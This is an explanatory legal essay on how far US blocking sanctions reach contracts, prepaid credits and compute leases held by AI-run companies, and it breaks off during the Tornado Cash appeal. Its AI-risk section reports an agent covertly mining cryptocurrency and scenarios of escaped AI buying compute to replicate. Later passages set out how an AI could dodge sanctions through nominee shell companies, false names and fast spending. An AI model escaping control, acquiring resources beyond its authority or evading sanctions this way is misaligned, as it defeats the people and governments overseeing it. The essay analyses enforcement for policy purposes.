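# How far blocking sanctions reach into contracts, services and prepaid compute held by AI-run companies

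## Blocking sanctions, and how an AI-run company could hold its wealth as compute and services

A blocking sanction is a government order that freezes the property of a particular person or company. In the United States, it covers anything in which the named party has an interest and bars Americans from doing business with that party. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these sanctions. Its targets include foreign governments, terrorists, drug traffickers and weapons proliferators. Familiar examples of frozen property are bank deposits and yachts.

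An AI-run company is a legal entity whose decisions an AI system in fact makes, whoever owns it on paper. Such a company would probably hold its wealth as compute and services rather than cash. It needs computing power to run on, and it might spend its cash early on rented chips, cloud credits, and contracts for data, software or human labor. Nobody appears to have put an AI-run company under a blocking sanction so far, so predictions about one have to rest on the rules as written and on what happened to other customers.

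### What blocking does to property

Once property is blocked, nobody may use it, move it or deal in it without government permission. OFAC describes such property in its FAQs as frozen and "not seized". The blocked person keeps legal title but loses the practical benefits of ownership. For example, a shipping company may return a parcel that it can't lawfully deliver because the destination country is embargoed, but it must keep a parcel in which a blocked person has an interest.

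Most of this power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Economic Sanctions* (2024), the President first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. This foreign element matters a good deal for a company with American owners. An executive order then names the first targets and sets criteria for adding more, and officials at the Treasury or the State Department choose the people and entities that fit. Naming a target this way is called designation, and it puts the target on OFAC's public list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List). Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, an entity is also blocked, even if it is not on any list, when blocked persons together own half of it or more.

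Presidents had invoked the statute in 77 national emergencies by September 2025, 46 of which were still in effect, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, later updated). The early emergencies targeted foreign states, while later ones targeted individuals and groups, including people behind malicious cyber activity. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the statute does not allow tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). Blocking continued after the ruling, and OFAC was still amending its blocking regulations that July.

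Confiscation goes further than blocking because the government takes title to the property. Congress deliberately left that power out of IEEPA in 1977. It added a version in 2001 for when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. That version has apparently been used only against Iraqi government assets, in March 2003, according to the January 2024 text of *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report by Casey and colleagues.

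The government ordinarily takes title to property through forfeiture, which requires going to court. Criminal forfeiture follows a conviction. In a civil case, the government sues the property itself and needs no conviction, but a statute must make that property forfeitable, usually because of a link to a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Forfeiture Trail for Russian Oligarchs’ Luxury Assets* describes this process for a yacht and an airplane, where the government relied on a statute covering property traceable to crimes such as IEEPA violations. A blocked company therefore keeps title to its assets if it leaves them in place, but could lose title if it tries to move them in violation of the freeze.

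Keeping title may be of little use to an owner if the freeze lasts for years. Emergencies under IEEPA have lasted more than nine years on average, and the first, which President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, is still in force. But OFAC can take an individual name off the list long before the emergency ends.

### What a provider has to do on the day

OFAC writes separate regulations for each sanctions program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), which cover human-rights abuse and corruption, are a convenient example because they are recent and much of their wording recurs in other programs. They include a warning that similar language may be interpreted differently in other programs.

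The rules bind US persons: citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, entities organized under US law along with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American cloud company is a US person. If one of its customers is put on the SDN List, the company's duties begin when it learns of the designation or when the notice is published in the Federal Register, whichever is earlier, so failing to read the Register is no defense.

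The provider's first duty is to stop dealing with the customer. It may not supply services to the customer or for the customer's benefit, or accept money or services from the customer, even under a contract made before the designation.

The provider must also keep any property it holds in which the customer has an interest. OFAC defines "interest" as an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect, and the property can be anything from cash to intangible and contingent rights. The provider may not close the account and return the balance, as a company normally would with an unwelcome customer, because that is a forbidden transfer. Money must go into a blocked account at a US financial institution, where it earns a commercially reasonable rate of interest and cannot be paid out without permission. OFAC can also have blocked property sold, with the net proceeds going into a blocked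 account in the owner's name.

The provider must then report the blocked property to OFAC within 10 business days. If it still holds the property on June 30, it must also file an annual report by September 30, a deadline that OFAC's *Reminder to File the 2026 Annual Report of Blocked Property* (2026) repeats.

OFAC can permit any of these forbidden things by issuing a license. A general license covers everyone who meets its terms, with no application. For example, one in the Global Magnitsky rules lets lawyers represent a blocked person in US courts but limits where their fees can come from. A specific license covers a single applicant, and OFAC decides case by case whether to grant it. A provider would normally need one of the two to keep a blocked customer's servers running.

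Providers take blocking sanctions seriously because of the penalties. In March 2024 the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, and the dollar amount rises with inflation. Willful violators face criminal fines of up to $1 million or up to 20 years in prison. These penalties fall on the provider, which has its own executives, lawyers and bank account, so the freeze can take hold without the sanctioned customer's cooperation.

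### How a company buys compute

Compute is processing time on computer chips. AI work mostly uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which are housed in large numbers in data centers. Few companies that use these GPUs own them. The rest rent, and the form of the rental determines what a customer holds when it is designated under sanctions.

The simplest arrangement is pay-as-you-go. The provider meters usage and bills for it afterward, as an electric company does. A customer on these terms has no prepaid balance with the provider and, if anything, owes it money.

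With prepaid credits, the customer instead pays in advance and draws the balance down as it uses the service. The balance is a promise of future service, although it looks like money on the screen. As a rule, its owner can spend it only with that provider, and it may expire.

Larger users reserve capacity by committing to a certain amount of computing for a year or several years in return for a lower price. Depending on the deal, they pay all, some or none of it up front. The largest deals are compute leases, which are contracts for a set amount of hardware over a set period. These can involve a deposit or a substantial advance payment, since the provider may have to buy the machines first.

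These commitments can run for years. CoreWeave, an American company that mainly rents out GPUs, reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that its weighted average contract length rose from four years to five, while its backlog of contracted revenue grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* (2026) reports that the backlog was about $104 billion by June 30, 2026, not counting more than $25 billion in new commitments.

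CoreWeave's backlog is the revenue it expects from committed customers if it can deliver the capacity, not the amount they have already paid. A company can have a five-year contract and have paid very little so far. CoreWeave's averages also reflect some very large buyers, with a single customer making up 85 percent of the backlog at the start of 2025, so a small AI-run company might get quite different terms.

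When a customer has paid in advance, the amount at stake is the unperformed portion, meaning the part of the contract that the provider has not yet delivered. Suppose a company pays $1.2 million for a year of steady computing and OFAC designates the company after three months. It has received $300,000 worth of computing and has paid another $900,000 for computing that does not exist yet.

Compute also loses its value faster under a freeze than an asset like a yacht, which will still exist after ten years even if it has rusted. An hour of GPU time that nobody uses is lost, and a chip that was worth renting at the start of a long freeze may be close to worthless by the end.

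### Why AI-risk researchers care

Some writers on AI risk expect that an AI with money would spend it on compute. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that an AI that can acquire cryptocurrency can, for practical purposes, acquire resources in general, and that this is a step toward self-replication because a copy needs hardware to run on. The paper notes that some evaluations of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. In one of its scenarios, an agent makes money through ordinary crypto trading, then buys compute and uses it to run cyberattacks. The seller might not know that the customer was an AI.

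The paper's evidence that this has begun is anecdotal. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke token and promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Neither case involved an AI renting servers for copies of itself, and the paper is an argument about where such incidents could lead.

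Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagined an escaped AI borrowing the methods of North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and crypto theft. The AI would spread copies of itself across scattered datacenters and put new funds into more ambitious projects. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, does not specify whether it would rent space in those datacenters or break in. This matters a lot for sanctions, because a freeze can reach a paying customer through the datacenter operator but does little about a copy on a hacked machine whose owner doesn't know it is there.

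Marino and Juels also explained why the form of the money matters. Governments can freeze accounts at banks. Cryptocurrency mostly removes that chokepoint, except at places such as exchanges, custodial wallets and the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency), which can freeze funds. Marino and Juels's list of control points also includes anywhere that crypto is exchanged for goods and services, which covers buying compute. So an AI that never used a bank might still have to deal with a company at a known address to get GPUs. Whether that helps enforce sanctions depends on the provider knowing whose account it is, since putting a name on the SDN List does little if the customer signed up under another one.

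The more hopeful argument comes from economics. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper first posted in November 2025, modeled an AI that doesn't care about human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc, for a payoff of E, or steal it, for a payoff of S if the humans don't respond. If they do respond, they take the zinc back and punish the AI, which ends up with −P. Thompson assumed S > E > −P, so theft is better than trade only when the AI gets away with it. The humans lose H if they let the theft go and C if they punish it.

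The AI moves first, based on how it expects the humans to respond. If they would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it (C < H), the threat of punishment is credible and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose more, it steals. Thompson concluded that credible sanctions may be enough to hold a "moderately powerful ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to lawful trade. They would fail against an AI far stronger than any government, which could evade or undo them, so for that case Thompson looked to other restraints, such as competition between AIs.

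"Sanctions" in this model means punishments in general, including fines, caps on electricity or compute, and loss of internet access. Thompson does not include OFAC listings, but one that cut off a company's servers would act much like a compute cap. The model's result depends on the punishment hurting the AI. If an AI could move its gains into prepaid compute that no government could touch, its payoff from theft followed by punishment would rise from −P back toward S. Once that payoff passed E, theft would be worthwhile even if the government was quite willing to act.

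Penalties may also have no effect on AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considered a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asked how anyone would keep its methods within acceptable limits. Kolt argued that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at enormous speed and scale. Kolt was writing about people governing agents that work for them, but the worry also applies to Thompson's argument, because penalties can't deter an AI that doesn't respond to threats.

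The argument about deterrence applies less well to blocking, which can work without deterring the AI because the provider cuts off the service for fear of a fine. Speed remains a problem, because a fast-moving AI could spend its money before OFAC named it as a sanctions target, and compute would be an obvious purchase.

The remaining claim to test is that a blocking sanction still reaches money after a company turns it into contracts and credits. This raises three questions. Is the customer's contractual right frozen when the provider has not yet delivered the computing? Must the provider stop even if the customer has paid in full and the machines are already running? If the service stops, what is left over, and who holds it?

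## Which AI-run companies the blocking power can reach

Those questions matter only if OFAC can lawfully block the company. There must be a national emergency and an executive order whose criteria the company meets. The company must also count as a "person" under OFAC's rules, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. None of these conditions has anything to do with AI. An offshore company that steals cryptocurrency would meet them fairly easily, but an American company that breaks no laws probably wouldn't.

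### The cyber sanctions order

OFAC doesn't seem to have a program aimed at AI-run companies, so it would have to sanction one under an existing program, most likely the cyber program. Obama (2015) created that program with Executive Order 13694, which declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. Presidents have since rewritten its criteria several times. Most of the present wording comes from Executive Order 14144, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2025).

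Under the main criterion, the Treasury must find that the target engaged in, was responsible for, or was complicit in cyber-enabled activity. The activity must have come from outside the United States or been directed by people outside it, at least in substantial part. It must have contributed to a threat to the country's national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to cause one. It must also involve one of six listed harms, such as disrupting computers, ransomware, election tampering, or taking money or trade secrets for private gain. The 2016 version required a "significant" threat, but the 2025 wording of this criterion requires only a threat.

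An AI-run company that stole cryptocurrency to pay for GPUs could fit this description. One that earned its money from freelance programming would not, because buying a lot of compute isn't one of the listed harms. OFAC couldn't use the cyber order against a company merely because an AI runs it.

The wording about location could also make the blocking power hard to use against an AI. The power covers activity from abroad and activity directed by "persons" abroad, and an AI is not obviously a person. If an AI launched attacks from a data center in Virginia with no human giving instructions, the Treasury might struggle to show that anything about the attacks was foreign. It could show this much more easily if the AI had rented a good share of its machines in Finland.

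OFAC can also block a company that hasn't hacked anyone. The order covers those who give "material" or "technological" support to the listed activities or to a blocked person, and those who sit on a blocked company's board. Other programs have similar provisions. For example, one order lets OFAC block those who supply goods or services to the North Korean government. An AI that sold services to anyone who paid could therefore get its company blocked because of a customer it had never checked.

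Since June 2025 these criteria have covered only foreign persons. *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Executive Order 14306) replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in both paragraphs that set them out. The White House said the change would prevent misuse against domestic political opponents (Defense One, 2025). It may not have changed much in practice, since the Congressional Research Service (2025) couldn't find a case in which the government had used the cyber sanctions against a domestic person.

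OFAC still uses the program. In November 2026 it added a Malaysian national with an address in Madagascar to the SDN List under a cyber tag, according to OFAC's *Cyber-related and Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations* (2026).

### The foreign interest

Executive Order 14306, the cyber order, does not define "foreign person", but OFAC might well apply the definition in the Global Magnitsky rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under that definition, a citizen of another country is a foreign person even if they are also an American citizen. A company is foreign unless it was organized solely under US law or exists solely in the United States.

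IEEPA separately requires a foreign interest in the property, whatever the executive order contains. The President's power extends to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). An AI has no nationality, so the foreign interest has to come from a company or a human being.

The blocking power clearly reaches an AI-run company that is registered in the Cayman Islands and rents GPUs in Texas. The company is a foreign person with an interest in its lease, and the lease is with an American provider. It would still be a foreign person if all its shareholders lived in the United States.

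Suppose the AI runs a Delaware company whose shares belong to someone in Singapore. A company organized solely under US law is probably not a foreign person, so OFAC couldn't designate it directly under the cyber order. But OFAC could designate the owner, and the company would then be blocked automatically because a blocked person owned at least half of it. The owner would have to meet the order's criteria too. Someone who knowingly lent their name to a hacking operation would probably qualify as a supporter. The case would be harder to make against someone who thought they were investing in a software business.

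OFAC has frozen the property of American entities before. In June 2022 it blocked Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust with about $1.3 billion in assets, because it concluded that the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov held an interest in it. OFAC (2025) wrote that this stopped the trust from selling everything and moving the money abroad.

An older example is the Holy Land Foundation, an American charity that OFAC accused of raising money for Hamas. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that Hamas had a beneficial interest in the charity's property because it stood to profit from the fundraising. In *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), a case about cryptocurrency software, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas relied on that decision and added that an interest doesn't have to be legally enforceable. So the blocking power might reach an American company if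 a foreigner expects to receive its profits, even if that foreigner has no shares and no contract.

IEEPA doesn't reach the property of a Delaware company with an American owner, American suppliers and no foreign creditors or beneficiaries. The government would have to use ordinary tools such as criminal charges, court orders and forfeiture.

A real company usually has some foreign dealings. It might pay a contractor in Manila or rent servers in Finland, which would give a foreigner an interest in that contract. This probably would not help OFAC much, because the company itself would still not be a foreign person and the cyber order would not cover it.

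### Whether an AI counts as a person

OFAC's rules define a "person" as an individual or an entity. The Global Magnitsky rules define an entity as "a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup, or other organization".

An AI system isn't obviously an individual or an entity. "Individual" normally means a human being, and a program on a server is not an organization in the everyday sense. But OFAC doesn't need to settle this to block an AI-run company, because the definition of "entity" includes corporations, regardless of who makes their decisions. OFAC could put the company on the SDN List without mentioning the AI.

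The question matters more if the AI never sets up a company and rents servers under a false name. The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that pools users' coins so that outsiders can't easily trace them. It runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain. OFAC designated it in August 2022, and again that November on wider grounds, because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it.

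The six users who sued in *Van Loon* argued, among other things, that Tornado Cash was autonomous software and therefore not a person that OFAC could designate. The district court agreed with OFAC that there was an organization as well as the software, made up of the founders, the developers and a "decentralized autonomous organization" (DAO), whose members hold tokens that let them vote on changes. The organization had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors, and set up a scheme for paying the intermediaries who handled withdrawals.

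The court used a dictionary definition of "association" that required OFAC to show only a body of individuals and a common purpose, not an express agreement between the members. The plaintiffs pointed out that some people held tokens without intending to vote, and the court compared those holders to stockholders who skip the shareholder meeting. The court also held that OFAC can name an organization without naming the people behind it.

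This standard would easily cover an AI working with a loose group of human helpers who had never registered anything, but an AI working alone would be harder to cover because there would be no body of individuals. Running a hundred copies of the model probably wouldn't change that. OFAC might rely on the terms "group" or "other organization" instead, but it would still have to explain what the members were.

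The decision is also weak authority because an appeals court reversed it in 2024. The appeals court held that the unchangeable smart contracts weren't property, and didn't settle whether Tornado Cash was an entity (Dynamis LLP's *Decentralized Tech Triumph* (2024)). Treasury took Tornado Cash off the SDN List in March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court.

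An AI that wants to avoid designation might therefore do better without a company, but large compute leases generally require a customer that can sign a contract.

### Control without ownership

An AI that uses companies can use several, and OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is poorly suited to that because it depends on ownership, not control. If a business's only blocked owner is a company with a 49 percent stake, the rule does not block the business, even if that company makes all the decisions. Davis Polk, a law firm, says OFAC deliberately chose a clear test that companies could apply, even though it would cover fewer businesses.

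Suppose OFAC blocks an AI-run company called Alpha. The AI then persuades a human acquaintance to register a second company, Beta, and hold all its shares. The AI runs Beta exactly as it ran Alpha. Blocked persons own none of Beta, so a cloud provider that checked the share register would find no problem.

OFAC could designate Beta as well. The cyber order covers foreign companies that a blocked person owns or controls, and companies that act on a blocked person's behalf. But OFAC must make a new decision for each company, and an AI may be able to register companies faster than OFAC can investigate them.

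There is also a legal difficulty, because the order requires control by a blocked *person*. If the AI runs Alpha and Beta side by side, neither company necessarily controls the other, and the AI that controls both may not be a person. OFAC would have to link the companies another way, for example by showing that Alpha's money paid for Beta. That would be simple if Beta took over Alpha's contracts the day after the designation, but much harder if Beta had been earning its own money for a year.

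OFAC has recently put more weight on control, and the biggest case so far involved GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco. According to OFAC's enforcement release, the firm's managers visited Kerimov at his estate in France in 2016, and he agreed to invest in an American technology company. His $20 million came through Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership.

OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018. The next month, GVA received a legal opinion that Prosperity wasn't blocked because no sanctioned person nominally owned half of it. The opinion also warned that no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. GVA kept managing the investment and took instructions from Kerimov's nephew, knowing that he spoke for Kerimov.

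OFAC counted four violations. GVA signed an agreement moving the $18.5 million stake to another company in the same structure, tried to sell the stake for $20 million, tried to sell it with two other investments for $50 million, and prepared to hand over shares worth at least $18.5 million. These add up to $107 million. OFAC imposed the maximum penalty, twice that amount, plus about $2 million for failing to answer a subpoena properly. The total was $215,988,868, even though three of the four deals never went through.

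The legal opinion didn't protect GVA, because OFAC argued that Kerimov still had a property interest in Prosperity through Heritage Trust. On this theory it doesn't matter who owns 50 percent of the partnership, since IEEPA covers any interest in property. OFAC also warned against relying on "formalistic ownership arrangements" without considering control or influence.

Prosecutors had made a similar argument in 2024 about a yacht that the sanctioned oligarch Viktor Vekselberg allegedly kept using after his stake dropped below half. According to King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era of Control-Based Sanctions* (2025), the prosecutors denied that the 50 Percent Rule was a "safe harbor", arguing that otherwise any sanctioned person could escape the sanctions by keeping less than half of a shell company.

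OFAC has also used this broad idea of a property interest in cases other than GVA. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) counts four such actions in 2025 against investment managers, trustees and similar professionals. They included two settlements that December, for $11,485,352 and $1,092,000, as Freshfields reported.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026) lists warning signs that a blocked person has given up property only on paper. They include a transfer close to the date of designation, a price that makes no commercial sense, a new owner with no relevant experience, and a blocked person who stays involved. In one example, a company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name, with new nominal owners, and carried on as before.

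If Alpha gave Beta its GPU leases for free in the week Alpha was designated, and the same AI kept using them, nearly all of these signs would be present. OFAC would very likely treat the leases as still blocked. But the guidance doesn't have the force of law, and it is meant for property in which a blocked person once had a documented interest, so it doesn't fit money that Beta earned itself.

Davis Polk objected that the guidance leaves companies without a clear rule. It noted that OFAC had relied on where the money came from and who influenced the decisions, without pointing to a hidden ownership stake. It also complained that OFAC had penalized firms that followed legal advice based on OFAC's own published rule. WilmerHale thought the guidance might help OFAC answer that complaint in future cases, since it gives companies some notice.

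The GVA case is strong evidence that OFAC will look past the share register, but the facts were unusually favorable to OFAC. GVA's managers had met the man who put up the money. A cloud provider dealing with Beta would see a new customer with a working bank account and a name that isn't on the sanctions list, and it might have no idea that an AI was involved.

### Freezing property during an investigation

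OFAC can block property while an investigation is pending, under a power listed in IEEPA. Under the Global Magnitsky rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, OFAC normally publishes the target's name in the Federal Register and adds it to the SDN List with a marker showing that the investigation is still going on.

OFAC can also issue a narrower order that freezes only specific property. It may send the order directly to a bank or other "transaction intermediary", which must promptly inform the affected customers it deals with. It isn't clear whether a cloud company would count as an intermediary, but OFAC could still publish the order or write to anyone it thinks has an interest in the property.

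This power could matter a lot against a company that can move its money in minutes. OFAC might freeze Beta's accounts on early evidence and work out the link to Alpha afterward. The regulation's notes on this power set no deadline for finishing the investigation, and a few months without servers could ruin a company that was later cleared. The power still requires a foreign interest, because that requirement applies to everything on IEEPA's list.

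### The tariff ruling and the 2026 bills

The Supreme Court's ruling against tariffs under IEEPA probably leaves the blocking power intact. The official summary of *Learning Resources* describes the verbs in the statute as actions a President might take in "sanctioning foreign actors" or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. Blocking property is a standard way to sanction foreign actors. Chief Justice Roberts also objected that no earlier President had used the statute to impose tariffs, but presidents have used it to block property for decades.

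The decision could still make more novel uses of the statute harder to defend. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts called for clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Jackson, writing alone, argued that Congress meant IEEPA only for freezing foreign-owned property. If a majority adopted her view, a slight foreign interest in an American company might no longer be enough to block the company.

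The *BLADE Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would use blocking sanctions against "model extraction", which means copying the abilities of a closed American AI model without permission, usually by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The Commerce Department would identify the foreign persons responsible, and the President would have to block their property under IEEPA unless he told Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the bill, whose full title is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, on August 5, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee.

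A similar House bill from April, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is milder on this point. It would prompt the government to consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed such a bill unanimously.

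The Senate bill would use the existing blocking power for a new purpose, against foreign persons that carry out extraction attacks. Its sponsors were clearly thinking of Chinese and Russian competitors, but it would cover any foreign person, defined in the usual way as an individual or an entity. An AI-run company in the Cayman Islands could fall under it by training its own AI on a closed American model's answers, if the model's terms of service specifically prohibited that. An AI trying to improve itself might plausibly do this, and the company could be blocked even if it hadn't stolen any money or broken into any computer.

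## What counts as property: contracts, services and software

Once OFAC has blocked a company, the freeze covers everything that counts as its property. If the company has spent most of its cash, its remaining property will mainly be contracts and credits. OFAC's definition of property easily covers both when the seller is an ordinary cloud provider. It is less clear whether the definition covers stored data, or computing bought through software nobody controls.

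### OFAC's definition

OFAC uses the same or a similar definition of property throughout its programs. *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) contains a recent version, a single sentence that lists more than fifty kinds of property, from bank deposits and stocks to ships, patents and the contents of safe deposit boxes. Near the end, the list includes "services of any nature whatsoever, contracts of any nature whatsoever", and then "any other property", whether tangible or intangible.

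The definition also includes "present, future, or contingent" interests. A future interest is a right that begins later, such as a lease on GPUs that the provider will install next spring. A contingent interest depends on something that may never happen, such as a refund that the provider owes only if it delivers late.

OFAC's cyber program uses the same list, word for word, which Levin, McDonald and colleagues quote in full in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*.

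OFAC defines "transfer" almost as broadly, as any act whose purpose or effect is to create, give up or alter a right in property. OFAC's examples include making a payment, signing an agreement and fulfilling a condition. A provider could therefore make a forbidden transfer without anyone deciding to, for example if its billing system automatically renewed a blocked customer's reservation for another year.

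### How compute and services fit

A compute lease is a contract, so it counts as property. The definition is broad enough to include it whether a lawyer would call it an equipment lease or a service agreement. The freeze therefore covers the company's right to computing that the provider has not yet delivered.

The freeze may also cover the machines. The provider owns them, but a customer with exclusive use of a particular rack of GPUs might have an interest in that rack, and OFAC counts interests "of any nature whatsoever". If OFAC took this view, the provider would need a license to rent the rack to someone else. The argument is much weaker for ordinary cloud computing, where the customer has a right to a certain amount of capacity but not to any particular machine.

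Prepaid credits also clearly count as property, since OFAC lists "obligations" as well as contracts. Customers can usually spend them with only one provider, but that probably doesn't matter, because the definition doesn't require that the owner be able to sell the property. Even free promotional credits that the provider can cancel at any time are probably a contingent interest.

An API (application programming interface) account lets a customer's software use a provider's software over the internet, for example to send questions to a commercial AI model. If the customer pays after use, the account has no balance to freeze. It probably still counts as property because it is based on a contract, although it may be worth nothing. The separate ban on supplying services matters far more for such an account than the freeze does.

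Contracts for human work, such as labeling data or writing software, are clearly property too. The freeze covers the company's right to the work.

Stored data is the hardest case. An AI-run company's most valuable files might be model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), perhaps including those of the AI that runs the company. Weights that the company trained itself look like intangible property, but if it downloaded them from a public website, it may own only a copy.

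IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as publications and films. A company could argue that model weights are information and that OFAC can't stop it from retrieving them. But OFAC has read this exemption narrowly. According to Pryor Cashman's *Get Your Popcorn Ready*, artworks are expressly exempt, yet OFAC announced in October 2020 that it could still prohibit deals in a work that serves mainly as an investment or a medium of exchange. OFAC might similarly argue that weights are more like working machinery than a book. Courts used to defer to OFAC's narrow readings, but they now have less reason to.

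### How courts have read "interest"

A blocked party can have an interest in money that it never received and has no legal right to keep, as two cases from the federal district court in Washington, D.C., show.

In 2003 Cliveden, an oil company based in Geneva, leased drilling rights from Sudapet, a Sudanese state company, and sent it $915,102. The wire accidentally passed through an American bank, and OFAC blocked it. Cliveden assigned its claim on the frozen money to a firm called Zarmach, and later paid Sudapet the same amount by another route.

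Zarmach asked for the frozen money back, arguing that Sudan had no ownership interest in it because the money had never reached Sudapet and Cliveden had since settled the debt. In 2010, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for OFAC in *Zarmach Oil Services, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury*. It held that an indirect, future or contingent interest was enough, and that only a transfer licensed by OFAC could end that interest, so settling the debt had not ended Sudan's interest. The court also held that blocking is not a "taking" for which the Constitution requires compensation.

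In *OKKO Business PE v. Lew* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered the blocking of a refundable deposit. OKKO, a Ukrainian company, wanted to bid in an oil auction run by a blocked Belarusian trading house, and every bidder had to deposit 200,000 euros. Losing bidders could demand their deposits back and would receive them within five banking days. A UK branch of Citibank blocked OKKO's payment in transit. OKKO told OFAC that it hadn't known about the sanctions and had since canceled the agreement.

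OFAC still refused to release the money, and the court upheld the refusal. It reasoned that the trading house would have controlled the deposit until OKKO asked for it back, and OKKO was likely but not certain to ask. The trading house's interest didn't have to be a legally enforceable right of ownership. OKKO couldn't end that interest by canceling, because only OFAC could do that.

These cases involved outsiders' money on its way to a blocked party. A blocked company has a much stronger interest in a year-long computing lease that it has signed and paid for, and the provider could not plausibly deny that interest. The provider could not unblock the lease by canceling it, nor could the company by assigning it to a friendly firm.

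A customer that pays an AI-run company in advance without checking the SDN List could lose its money, as OKKO did, even if the contract promises a full refund.

### What the end of *Chevron* changes

Both rulings relied on deference to OFAC. For forty years courts followed *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, when they reviewed a federal agency's reading of a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that if the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable agency interpretation, even if it would have chosen a different one. In *OKKO* the court gave OFAC more deference than that, asking only whether OFAC's reading of its own regulation was "plainly wrong", a test it took from the D.C. Circuit's earlier *Consarc* decisions.

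In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means and adopt the best reading, not just a permissible one.

*Loper Bright* doesn't automatically undo the older sanctions cases. The Supreme Court said it was not disturbing earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The government soon used this point when two Afghans whom OFAC had sanctioned asked a court to reconsider its ruling against them. Government lawyers replied that *Loper Bright* gave the court no reason to do so (Export Compliance Daily's *Chevron Decision Doesn't Call for Review of Magnitsky Sanctions Under IEEPA* (2024)).

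OFAC also has a stronger claim than most agencies to define its terms. IEEPA authorizes the President to issue regulations "prescribing definitions", and the court in *Zarmach* treated OFAC's definitions as having the force of law partly for that reason. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency this kind of power expressly. A court could accept OFAC's broad definition of "interest" on this ground without relying on *Chevron*.

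Another reason lawyers disagree about how much deference survives is that sanctions are part of foreign policy. The law firm Curtis (2024) thought courts might keep deferring to OFAC because they traditionally defer to the executive on foreign affairs and national security. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling makes that less certain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* argues that the most important part of the ruling was the Court's refusal to read IEEPA's text more broadly just because the case involved foreign affairs.

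*Loper Bright* matters little for most challenges to sanctions. Jeremy Paner, a sanctions lawyer, points out in Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Discusses Impact of Supreme Court Loper Bright Decision* that people usually argue that OFAC was wrong about the facts, and the ruling has no effect on that kind of claim.

OFAC should be able to block an ordinary compute lease under any of these approaches. Contract rights are property in the everyday legal sense, and the statute itself contains the words "any interest". OFAC needs courts to defer to its interpretation only for more doubtful kinds of property, and it lost the main case about one of them.

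### The Tornado Cash appeal

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided the Tornado Cash appeal in November 2024. Its decision depended on how the cryptocurrency mixer's software worked.

Tornado Cash's main smart contracts were pools that processed deposits and withdrawals without a human operator. A user who wanted to hide the source of 100 Ether, a cryptocurrency, sent it to a pool and received a kind of password. Anyone with that password could later withdraw 100 Ether to a different wallet. An observer could easily match the deposit to the withdrawal if only one person was using the pool, but this became very hard when thousands were.

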